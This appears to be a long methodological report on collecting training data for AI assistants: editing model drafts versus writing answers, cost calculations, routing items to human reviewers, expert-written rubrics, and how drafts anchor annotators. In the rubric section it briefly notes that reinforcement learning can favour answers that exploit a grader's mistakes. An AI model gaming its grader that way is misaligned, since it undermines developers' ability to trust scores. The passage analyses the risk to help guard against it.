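Annotators agreed moderately well on which of two answers was better, but they rarely marked exactly the same passages. They may still have agreed about the faults, because nobody had asked them to mark every one. The developer therefore can't treat an unmarked sentence as approved.

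A model that rewrites a draft may also replace one error with another. If it suggested the hottest setting, it may not know the right one and could choose another wrong setting. CH-Wang and colleagues automatically rejected chains with changes of the wrong size or in several places at once, but this check couldn't detect false corrections. If accuracy matters, the annotator should approve each rewrite or supply the correct fact.

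### Why small differences may teach more

Two separately written answers differ in many ways. One answer to a question about ironing might give the right heat setting, but also be longer, friendlier and set out as a list. If an annotator prefers it, that pair alone doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. Training needs many more comparisons, including some where the preferred answer is shorter, less friendly or not a list. If annotators often prefer longer answers for reasons other than length, the model may still learn to favour length.

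An edit can remove most of these differences. Versions 1 and 2 of the candle-wax answer share their first 25 words, then one continues "its hottest" and the other "a low". Direct preference optimisation compares the total log-probability of the two answers, and the model gives those 25 words the same probability in both, so they cancel. The words after the change are also the same, but their probabilities differ slightly because they follow different text. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the words that give the iron's setting.

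D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea with a method called CLAIR. An open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote answers to 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each one while keeping most of it intact. In one case, the revision changed the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three. A model made all the revisions, so the results are only indirect evidence about human editing.

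Training on these pairs raised the open model's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 percentage points from 41.45%. Training on existing comparisons between other models' answers to the same prompts raised it by at most 2.70 points.

GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than the model it corrected, so the gain might have come from its better answers alone, not from the small differences within each pair. To test this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made another dataset in which GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt without seeing the draft. They concluded that CLAIR succeeded mainly because the answers in each pair were similar. They also found that training on high-quality answers can make a model worse if the pairs differ in too many ways.

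The revised answers in CLAIR pairs differed from the originals almost as much as two separate answers from the open model differed from each other. On average, it took 1,108 single-character changes to turn one answer in a CLAIR pair into the other, compared with 1,258 for two separate answers. The CLAIR pairs shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for the separate answers. A human editor who fixed only one date would produce a much more closely matched pair.

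CH-Wang and colleagues examined the size of the change more closely by training the same small model on several kinds of pairs. Four people judged the resulting answers, which the researchers scored with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate answers, compared by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| The draft and a version with the first fault rewritten | 277 | 1525 |
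| The draft and a version with all the faults rewritten | 277 | 1612 |
| Neighbouring versions in the chain (a sample) | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions in the chain (all) | 1,303 | 1634 |

The original model scored 1383. The 169-point gap between the first and last rows means people would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 73% of the time. This is fairly good evidence for collecting marked passages instead of plain comparisons, although the human judges compared only 263 pairs of answers.

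The evidence for making each difference as small as possible is much weaker. The full chain led complete rewrites by only 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time, and the lead isn't statistically significant. Pairs with only the first fault rewritten did worse than complete rewrites, despite their smaller differences. The sample of later steps had differences about the same size as those in the first-fault pairs but scored 95 points higher, perhaps because it covered faults throughout the answers, so variety may matter more than the size of each change.

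Closely matched pairs can also cause problems in training. Direct preference optimisation only requires the gap between the two answers' probabilities to grow, so a model can meet this requirement by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the answers are nearly identical, lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. CH-Wang and colleagues found that this method could make the model break down completely when trained on their chains of edits. They used a variant from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues that controls whether each probability rises or falls. A developer that switches from comparisons to edits should therefore retest its training method as well as its data.

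D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think that Meta had answers edited for Llama 3 to increase the difference in quality, not to keep the texts similar. An annotator who improves the preferred answer as much as possible may produce an excellent demonstration but a less precise preference pair.

### A sample editing instruction

Editors tend to change more than a developer expects. Artemova and colleagues recommended changing 20% to 40% of each draft, but their editors changed 70% on average. Some said the range was hard to keep to and that rewriting a whole section could work better than correcting parts of it.

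In one example, a user asked which colours light up in the game Simon, and the draft listed orange instead of yellow. The editor corrected the colour but also reworded the rest of the sentence and added an explanation of the rules. Replacing one word would have answered the question and made a cleaner preference pair.

The *Beemo* guidelines encouraged such changes because they asked for text that sounded human. They even suggested adding "a personal touch", which could teach an assistant to invent personal experiences. A project that wants accurate answers and closely matched pairs needs a different instruction, such as this one:

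1. Read the user's message, the whole draft and the feedback before you change anything.
2. If the draft needs no changes, choose "Nothing to edit". If you would have to rewrite more than half of it, choose "Reject". We pay for your time in both cases.
3. Correct false statements, dangerous advice, and anything that fails to answer the user's request. Add information only if the user needs it. Delete repetition and empty phrases.
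4. Leave correct sentences alone, even if you would have worded them differently. Keep the order, tone and format unless they cause a problem for the user.
5. Check the facts you leave as well as the ones you change. By submitting the answer, you confirm that all of it is correct.
6. Act on every point in the feedback. If you think a point is wrong, leave that part of the draft unchanged and explain why. A reviewer will decide.
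7. If you find a serious fault that the feedback doesn't mention, correct it and mark the change as your own.
8. List each change with its reason, and give a source for any fact you corrected.

The seventh rule allows an accurate demonstration even when the people giving feedback have missed something. If the developer also wants to train an editing model, it can use the marks to leave those examples out, or add the missing point to the feedback first.

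For the candle-wax draft, the editor might write, "I deleted the greeting because it adds nothing. I changed the iron setting from hottest to low because high heat can scorch the cloth (source: the care label guide). I deleted the claim about leather because a hot iron can damage it (source: the sofa manufacturer's advice)." A reviewer can check each change against the draft without guessing what the editor was trying to do.

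## Calculating the savings and dividing the work

Editing drafts saves money only if annotators save more time on good drafts than they lose on bad ones. A developer can estimate this before hiring anyone.

### The cost of an edited answer

Suppose an annotator earns a wage w and takes time s to write an answer from scratch, including any fact-checking. The answer costs w·s. If the annotator starts from a draft instead, the developer pays g for the model to write it, and the annotator spends time v reading and checking it. Annotators edit a share e of the drafts, which takes a further time d each. They reject a share r and write those answers from scratch, and they accept the rest unchanged. The average cost is

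cost with drafts = g + w(v + e·d + r·s)

Drafts are worth using when this is less than w·s. The table shows two cases with illustrative numbers: a wage of $40 an hour, 30 minutes to write, 8 to check, 10 to edit, and a negligible model cost.

| | Good drafts (e = 0.5, r = 0.2) | Poor drafts (e = 0.4, r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every draft | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Editing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes | 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes |
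| Rewriting | 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes | 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes |
| Average time | 19 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average cost | $12.67 | $20.00 |
| Cost of writing from scratch | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Good drafts save annotators 11 minutes per answer, or 37%. When the drafts are poor, annotators save 12 minutes on each of the 40% they can use but lose 8 minutes on each of the 60% they check and then throw away, so they save no time overall.

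Model costs rarely matter, since a five-cent draft costs the same as about 4.5 seconds of an annotator's time at $40 an hour. Extra human steps matter much more. If three people each spend five minutes commenting on a draft before anyone edits it, as a project modelled on HelpSteer3 might require, the average total working time for good drafts rises from 19 minutes to 34, and writing from scratch takes less.

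If annotators have a way to recognise a hopeless draft in two minutes instead of eight, the average time spent on a poor draft falls from 30 minutes to 26.4.

It is tempting to cut checking time on the other drafts as well. With two minutes of checking instead of eight, good drafts would take 13 minutes on average, but annotators would miss more errors. The developer should therefore compare the cost of answers that are good enough to use:

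cost per usable answer = average cost / share of answers that pass an audit

If 95% of answers written from scratch pass the audit but only 80% of edited ones do, a usable written answer costs $21.05 and a usable edited one $15.83. Editing stays cheaper until its pass rate falls to about 60%. If the audit takes six minutes at the same wage, it adds $4 to the cost of each answer, whether or not it passes, and the saving from editing shrinks from 25% to 18%. These figures hold only if the audit catches the failures and the developer discards them.

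### Measured savings

When Bonaldi and colleagues collected their hate-speech dialogues, the annotation tool timed the experts in all three modes, which allows a direct comparison between writing and editing.

| Mode | Seconds per turn | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 235.5 | – |
| Choosing and editing suggestions turn by turn | 165.3 | 30% |
| Editing a complete draft | 96.5 | 59% |

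Some of this saving may come from marking sources rather than writing replies. Annotators had to mark the passage in a source document that supported each reply, and in the assisted modes software had already suggested one. The time also depended heavily on the language, ranging from 68 seconds a turn in Italian to 286 in English, so a developer can't assume that the same percentages will hold for another project.

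Bonaldi and colleagues also had annotators correct machine translations of finished English dialogues. This took 31 seconds a turn in Italian, 85 in Spanish, 134 in Polish and 180 in Maltese. The differences suggest how much draft quality matters, since translation software has had less Polish and Maltese text to learn from. But nobody translated the dialogues from scratch, so the times don't show whether starting from a draft saved time. The Italian figure is also hard to believe, because the edit rate was above 1. This means that annotators made more changes than there were words in the final text, apparently in half a minute for a turn of about two sentences.

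*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the savings from using GPT-3 to label training data for smaller models, with nobody checking the labels. Labelling the sentiment of a film review cost as little as $0.002 with GPT-3, compared with $0.11 for a human. GPT-3's labels are less accurate, so the researchers compared the cost of reaching the same performance in the trained model. For film reviews, a model trained on $1.10 of GPT-3 labels performed as well as one trained on $27.50 of human labels, a saving of 96%. Across nine tasks, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%.

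These savings applied only to small budgets, and human labels gave the best results when the budget was large. The researchers simulated human labelling by using each dataset's existing labels, and they took the price from a Google list. They left out the cost of choosing annotators and designing the GPT-3 prompts.

None of these studies timed people writing and editing answers for an AI assistant, and the savings there could be quite different. An assistant's answer may contain many facts. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers averaged 2.4 minutes a sentence, so at that rate ten factual sentences would take 24 minutes to check. With that checking time, even the good drafts in the example would take 35 minutes on average. Someone writing from scratch has to check facts too, but can take them from a reliable source, while an editor has to find a source for whatever the model claimed.

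A developer can measure the missing numbers in a pilot. It could randomly assign 100 prompts to writing from scratch and 100 to editing model drafts, and have the software separately log the time spent checking, editing and rewriting. Auditors shouldn't know which method produced an answer.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The averages hide large differences between prompts. A model may nearly always write a usable answer about boiling eggs and nearly always fail on inheritance law, so the developer could use model drafts for the first topic and have people write the answers for the second from the start. But it is hard to tell which prompts the model can answer well before anyone has checked its drafts.

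One clue is whether the model contradicts itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, had ChatGPT label each item seven times, with the question worded differently each time. One version was a plain instruction, another was multiple choice, and another suggested an answer and asked ChatGPT whether it agreed. The researchers measured the spread of the answers by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

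where p is the share of the seven answers that gave a particular label. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, a six-to-one split 0.41 and a four-to-three split 0.68. The items with the lowest entropy kept ChatGPT's majority label and the others went to people.

The table shows F1 scores for a small model trained either on labels from people alone or on one of two mixtures in which ChatGPT supplied 40% of the labels. These scores measure accuracy from 0 to 100 and give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

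| Task | All labels from people | ChatGPT's 40% chosen at random | ChatGPT's 40% chosen by low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 88.2 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Type of question | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 83.4 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| A tweet's stance on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Whether a conversation will turn hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 64.2 |

Choosing by entropy beat choosing at random on every task, but it matched human labels only on news topics, where Li and colleagues estimate that it cut costs by 33%. On the abortion and conversation tasks, giving ChatGPT any share of the work lowered quality. These scores are out of date because ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023, but a model can still give the same wrong answer all seven times, which produces an entropy of 0.

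Asking ChatGPT how confident it was worked less well. It reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 94.3% of the news stories, which left little to sort by. On the sentence pairs, its more confident labels were less accurate.

More recent tests also show that uncertainty isn't always the best guide to which items people should label. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdAgent*, compared several methods with the share of human labels fixed at 5% or 15%. On a COVID-19 diagnosis task, Li and colleagues' uncertainty-based method reached 68.6% accuracy, while a method that gives people a varied sample reached 94.6%. On film genres, Li and colleagues' method did better, with 84.7% against 68.1%. A language model's uncertainty can't help much when the model is bad at the whole task, as GPT-4o mini was at the diagnoses.

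Qin and colleagues' own system alternates between models and people, and they published its costs for one task, sorting posts about disasters. A language model first labelled every post for $0.56 and was right 76.9% of the time. After ten more rounds, accuracy was 89.4% and the total cost was $12.43. People labelled only 15% of the posts, but their work cost $8.10 and produced about two-thirds of the improvement. At the same rate, having people label every post would have cost $54.

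Entropy is easy to apply to comparisons, because the developer can check whether a model picks the same one of two answers each time. It is harder to apply to written answers, because a model can word the same advice in several ways. The developer would have to compare the drafts' claims rather than their wording.

A human label may also add little even when a model is uncertain. If two birthday poems are equally funny, both the model and people will be uncertain which is better, and paying for people's opinions teaches the reward model very little. Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, therefore tried to predict the benefit of human labels directly. They took comparisons that both people and a language model had labelled, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label, and used the results to train a predictor of how well a given mixture would work.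 This let them choose the comparisons where they expected a human label to help most. The resulting mixtures gave better reward models than human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with a moderate safety risk. However, the developer has to pay for both kinds of label on thousands of comparisons before it can train the predictor.

### Reviewing the likeliest errors within a budget

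Most developers know how many human labels they can afford and want to use them where the model is probably wrong. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete procedure for this.

1. A model labels all N items.
2. A second model, the critic, reads each item with its label and estimates the probability ε that the label is wrong.
3. The developer sets a budget of B human reviews and converts each ε into a probability π that a person will review the item.
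4. People review the selected items and correct the labels. The other items keep the model's label.
5. The developer trains on all N items, with a loss that allows for the way the reviewed items were selected.

The researchers tested three rules for the third step. Suppose a model has chosen the better answer in five comparisons, the critic's estimates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the developer can afford two reviews. Under thresholding, people review the two comparisons with the highest estimates. Under normalisation, each comparison gets a review probability of

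π = B × ε / (sum of all the ε)

The estimates here add up to 2, so the probabilities of review equal the estimates, and a comparison the critic rates as probably right still has a 10% chance of review. Exponential weighting is a compromise that uses a smooth curve to push most probabilities towards 0 or 1.

The training loss in the last step is

loss = (1/N) Σ [ℓₘ + (ℓₕ − ℓₘ) × δ/π]

where ℓₘ is an item's loss with the model's label, ℓₕ is its loss with the human label, and δ is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes each reviewed item stand in for similar items that nobody reviewed. If a person happens to review a comparison that had a 10% chance, the correction counts ten times. On average this gives the same loss as human labels for everything, but a few heavily weighted items can throw the training off course.

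This happened in the experiments. GPT-4o acted as both labeller and critic on six datasets, and the researchers trained small models on the results. On a set of car photographs, accuracy was only 11.5% with normalisation, compared with 86.0% with thresholding. The next table shows the accuracy with thresholding on all six datasets.

| Task | People label everything | GPT-4o labels everything | People review the likeliest errors | Share reviewed |
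|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 18% |
| Irony in tweets | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 34% |
| Questions about medical scans | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 30% |
| Models of car | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 10% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 12% |
| Items of clothing | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 22% |

On five of the six tasks, reviewing a tenth to a third of the labels gave results within two points of reviewing them all. The researchers describe this as saving up to 90% of human costs. That is too generous, because they counted unreviewed items rather than hours or money, and the items a critic flags probably take people longer than average to review. They also set the share of labels to be reviewed equal to GPT-4o's error rate on each task, which they knew because the datasets already had correct labels. A developer with new data would have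 to estimate that rate from a sample labelled by people.

These averages also don't show that errors missed by both the labeller and the critic stay in the data, because no one reviews items below the threshold. If both models prefer long answers, for example, no person will see the comparisons where they wrongly chose the longer one. The developer can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen items.

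Using a different model as the critic may help too. In separate tests, the best results usually came when the critic and labeller were different models. Lin and colleagues suggest testing several models on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic. Critics also found errors more efficiently when they wrote out their reasoning first.

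All the tasks had a fixed list of possible labels. For a demonstration, the critic would have to estimate the chance that a draft needs editing, and the developer could send the riskiest drafts to editors and accept the rest. These experiments don't test whether critics can do this reliably enough for long answers.

### From writing answers to comparing them

A developer can also save money by asking people for something other than an answer, as Meta did with *Llama 2* in 2023. Meta began with millions of examples from outside sources, found many of them poor, and got better results from a much smaller set written by its vendors' annotators. It stopped collecting these demonstrations after 27,540.

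The researchers examined 180 examples by hand, comparing annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's answers to the same prompts. They were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. Paying people to write more demonstrations therefore made little sense, so Meta moved its effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them.

Meta checked only 180 examples and didn't say how often the model matched or beat the annotators. But it gave reasons why having annotators compare answers should work better than having them write their own. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained on their answers learns from the bad ones as well as the good. A model that learns by imitation is also limited by how well the best annotator writes, whereas people can recognise answers better than any they could write.

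Comparisons aren't cheap in total, however. Lambert estimates that a small six-week contract costs about $500,000 and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they didn't use in their final models. Meta also had to buy new comparisons each time the model changed.

Comparisons are also less informative when the answers are close in quality. Meta had its annotators record how much better the chosen answer was, and its reward model for helpfulness predicted clear choices much more accurately than close ones.

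| Annotator's verdict on the chosen answer | Choices the reward model predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Guessing between two answers would score 50%. As models improve, more pairs will probably consist of two fluent, plausible answers, and an annotator who says only "B is slightly better" will give the developer little to learn from.

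### Rubrics written by experts and applied by models

A rubric gets more out of an expert's time, because a model can apply it to any number of answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large example. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten for each.

HealthBench uses rubrics to evaluate models, but developers can also use rubrics for training. The datasets in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 human-written criteria per general prompt and 18.0 per science or mathematics problem. Each criterion has a weight and a yes-or-no answer.

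Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how experts working for Surge AI write criteria that a model can apply. An expert first reads several model answers and restates what the user wants, which prevents overly literal criteria. For example, if a user writes in fluent Spanish about an economics article and asks for help improving their Spanish, a rubric that rewards lists of beginners' vocabulary would be useless.

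The expert then tests each criterion on the model that will do the grading:

1. Write the criterion and grade a sample answer by hand.
2. Check that the grader gives the same verdict, and reword the criterion if it doesn't.
3. Change the answer so that the correct verdict is the opposite, and check that the grader's verdict changes too.

One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader objected to the words "his heart". The expert fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. For factual criteria, experts put the correct answer in the text of the criterion so the grader doesn't have to remember it.

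Surge's experts wrote rubrics for 1,000 training prompts, with a median of 19 criteria each. After training on them, a 4-billion-parameter model raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests from other developers by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The gains on the outside tests make it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one grader. Surge sells this kind of work, though, so independent results would be more persuasive.

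The best cost figures come from medicine. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI system that turns recorded appointments into medical notes. Before writing each rubric, a clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score over three rounds of grading by a model. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

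Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, at a cost of about $29.50, which implies a wage of $100 an hour. If a clinician needed ten minutes to grade a note by hand, at a cost of about $16.70, the rubric would pay for itself by the second note. A model could write a rubric for about two cents.

Expert rubrics seem affordable for a large developer, although *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls their cost prohibitive. At $29.50 each, 5,000 rubrics would cost $147,500, less than a third of the price of Lambert's small contract. But Shah and colleagues' rubrics had a median of five criteria. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of criteria, a rubric with 19 would cost about $112, excluding a second expert's review.

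The price gap still makes model-written rubrics attractive. Human-written rubrics were scarce, so in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. This shortcut is sensible when a trustworthy reference answer exists, but many open-ended requests don't have one.

Shah and colleagues also tested how closely model-written rubrics matched the clinicians'. They used each rubric to rank the same notes and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the early experiments, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. In the later ones, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 among the clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between the clinicians' and the model's. But by then the notes had improved to a median score of about 95%, and small differences between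 good notes are hard to rank. The researchers were mostly testing their own company's product, and recording what a patient said is a narrower task than answering a medical question.

A tau of 0.4 means that, ties aside, two rubrics rank about 70% of pairs in the same order and about 30% in opposite orders. Rubrics written by two qualified clinicians therefore often differed on which note was better, so more than one opinion is needed even when the writers are experts.

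Applying rubrics also takes time. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), grading took up a substantial share of the time needed to train a small model on HealthBench. Training with fixed rubrics took 25 hours, and two methods that revised the rubrics during training would have taken an estimated 51 and 60 hours. Revision can still be worthwhile, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer provides a training signal. The model did better after 22.5 hours with revised rubrics than after 25 hours with fixed ones.

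Cheaper graders make more mistakes. *RubriX* (2026) describes a small, fast grader that chose exactly the right level on a rubric 75.4% of the time after training on up to 25 examples per criterion. Two other graders were right 57.1% and 49.8% of the time. Choosing among several levels is harder than answering yes or no, but errors add up even with yes-or-no criteria. A grader that is right 95% of the time will average about one mistake per answer on a rubric with 19 criteria. Reinforcement learning can then favour answers that benefit from those mistakes.

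Even a perfect grader would miss whatever the expert left out of the rubric. An answer about the chirping smoke alarm could bury the advice in a page of waffle and still get full marks if none of the annotator's three criteria covered length or clarity. Comparisons avoid this problem because a person who sees both answers can prefer the clearer one without having thought of clarity as a criterion in advance. A developer that switches to rubrics should therefore keep buying some comparisons and look for cases where people prefer the answer with the lower rubric score.

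Experts can also start from a model's draft of the rubric, as Shah and colleagues allowed their clinicians to do. The same formula applies, with s as the time needed to write a rubric from scratch. But checking the draft may take longer than it appears, because the clinician has to notice missing criteria as well as wrong ones.

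## How drafts influence the people who edit them

The cost formula includes the time an annotator spends checking a draft, but not how reading the draft can change what the annotator thinks the answer should be. The edited draft may therefore be better than what the annotator would have written alone, because the model included something they would have forgotten, or worse, because they trusted a mistake.

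A pilot that compares the cost of writing and editing could also compare the quality of the results. None of the studies below makes that comparison for assistant answers. Their evidence comes from simpler tasks and from medicine.

### Anchoring on suggested labels

Anchoring occurs when a suggestion shifts an annotator's judgement towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text marked "from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quotation under each condition.

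| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often in every condition, so they hadn't stopped reading. But those who saw suggestions labelled the conversations differently. Annotators who saw suggestions as text found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 quotations, compared with 4 for unassisted annotators.

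This doesn't prove that the labels got worse, because the themes were subjective and the researchers had no expert answer key. Unassisted annotators may have overlooked some themes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what a text reveals about its writer, such as that they are vegetarian. On texts where people and a model had disagreed, the people's original labels were nearly always right, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the cases, some of which the model found.

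Tasks with known answers can show whether suggestions help or harm the people who see them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience protected them only partly. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice.

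### Studies that found a gain or little harm

Suggestions had better results in several studies of language labelling. In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*, Greinacher and Horn (2018) had 66 participants mark names in documents. Suggestions improved the quality and quantity of their work, even when the software found only half the names. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found that annotators marked the grammatical structure of sentences faster and more consistently when they corrected an accurate program's output, with no loss of quality.

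Annotators can also be willing to reject suggestions. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested automatic suggestions for FrameNet, a scheme that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. Annotators discarded 19.68% of the suggestions and fully accepted only 6.61%. The finished labels were about as similar to the suggestions as they were to labels made without suggestions. The suggestions didn't save much time.

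*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), a study of two datasets from expert fields, reported a small bias towards the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions agreed with annotators without them as often as the latter agreed with each other. In one dataset, however, the bias persisted after the suggestions stopped.

Names and grammar have fairly clear rules, so an annotator can recognise a wrong suggestion fairly confidently. Themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation, so a plausible suggestion can more easily determine the annotator's choice. Editing assistant answers involves both kinds of judgement. An editor can look up a date, but deciding whether an answer needs a warning is closer to labelling themes, as in Schroeder and colleagues' study.

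### Errors in drafts that read well

Editors can overlook an error in a draft without being persuaded by it. If a sentence sounds right, an editor may never stop to consider a false claim in it, even one they would have rejected if asked about it directly.

The closest evidence on long answers comes from a study of doctors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four drafts contained serious errors, including outdated vaccination advice and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one doctor corrected all four. According to the PcMED Project's summary, 90% called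 the drafts trustworthy. The study had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of these errors the doctors would have made themselves.

Training people about AI may not be enough to keep them from being misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly gave physicians trained in AI either error-free or partly wrong advice from a language model. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with the faulty advice, according to a newsletter by the physician Patel.

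Editing can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of dictation usually know what the speaker meant, but someone editing an assistant's answer may have nothing comparable to check it against. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A draft about the chirping smoke alarm could correctly explain how to change the battery but fail to mention that old alarms wear out, and nothing on the screen would prompt the editor to add this.

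Good writing may cause these failures, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found fewer errors in answers with a more assertive tone, which is consistent with the idea. A developer could test the idea by putting the same false claim into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The crowdworkers believed that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. The crowdworkers caught 82% of the errors that changed a digit and about 77% of those that used a number from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions.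 If editing works the same way, editors will fix a misspelt drug name more reliably than advice that misapplies a medical guideline.

### From labels to long answers

Most of these experiments used labels, which an annotator can change with a click. Beck and colleagues found that people who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections than those who only had to click "incorrect". The two groups were about equally accurate, at 68% and 66%, because those who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures. Replacing a paragraph in a long answer takes much more work, so annotators are probably more tempted to accept the draft.

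Editors of long answers also have more freedom. They can keep the draft's content while rewriting every sentence, or keep an opening they would never have written. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* shows one reply in which the physician left the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient in the second. In another, the physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply.

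A high edit rate is therefore weak evidence of independent thought. Someone can reword most of an answer without questioning its main recommendation.

### Loss of variety

If 500 annotators each answer a prompt from scratch, the assistant learns from 500 styles, but if they all edit drafts from one model, much of that model's style will remain, even if every answer is accurate. No individual editor has done anything wrong, and a reviewer who reads one answer at a time won't notice the shared style.

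Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to each other than those written alone, but GPT-3 had no such effect. The similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed, while people's own sentences stayed as varied as when they wrote alone. Editors start with a complete draft, so they may keep even more of the model's text. In Bonaldi and colleagues' study, dialogues repeated more phrases when annotators started from drafts, which supports this.

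Variety matters more for prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a birthday poem, than for prompts with only a few, such as a question about how to reset a router. An assistant trained on 500 edited versions of one model's birthday poems will probably write similar ones.

### Why the usual measures improve

Bias from suggestions is hard to see because it improves both the model's score against annotators' labels and the agreement between annotators, and developers use these figures to judge quality.

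Suppose annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, and half of the answers are safe. Working alone, each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time. Now suppose a model suggests a label for each answer. Each annotator copies the suggestion on a random half of the answers and judges the rest alone.

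| | No suggestions | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's accuracy | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 73% | 79% |
| Model's score against unassisted labels | – | 62% | 74% |
| Model's score against assisted labels | – | 81% | 87% |

Suggestions from the weaker model make the annotators less accurate, but the annotators agree with each other more because they copy the same mistakes. Agreement also rises with suggestions from the better model, so a developer who sees only the level of agreement can't tell whether the suggestions helped. The rise remains after correcting for chance agreement.

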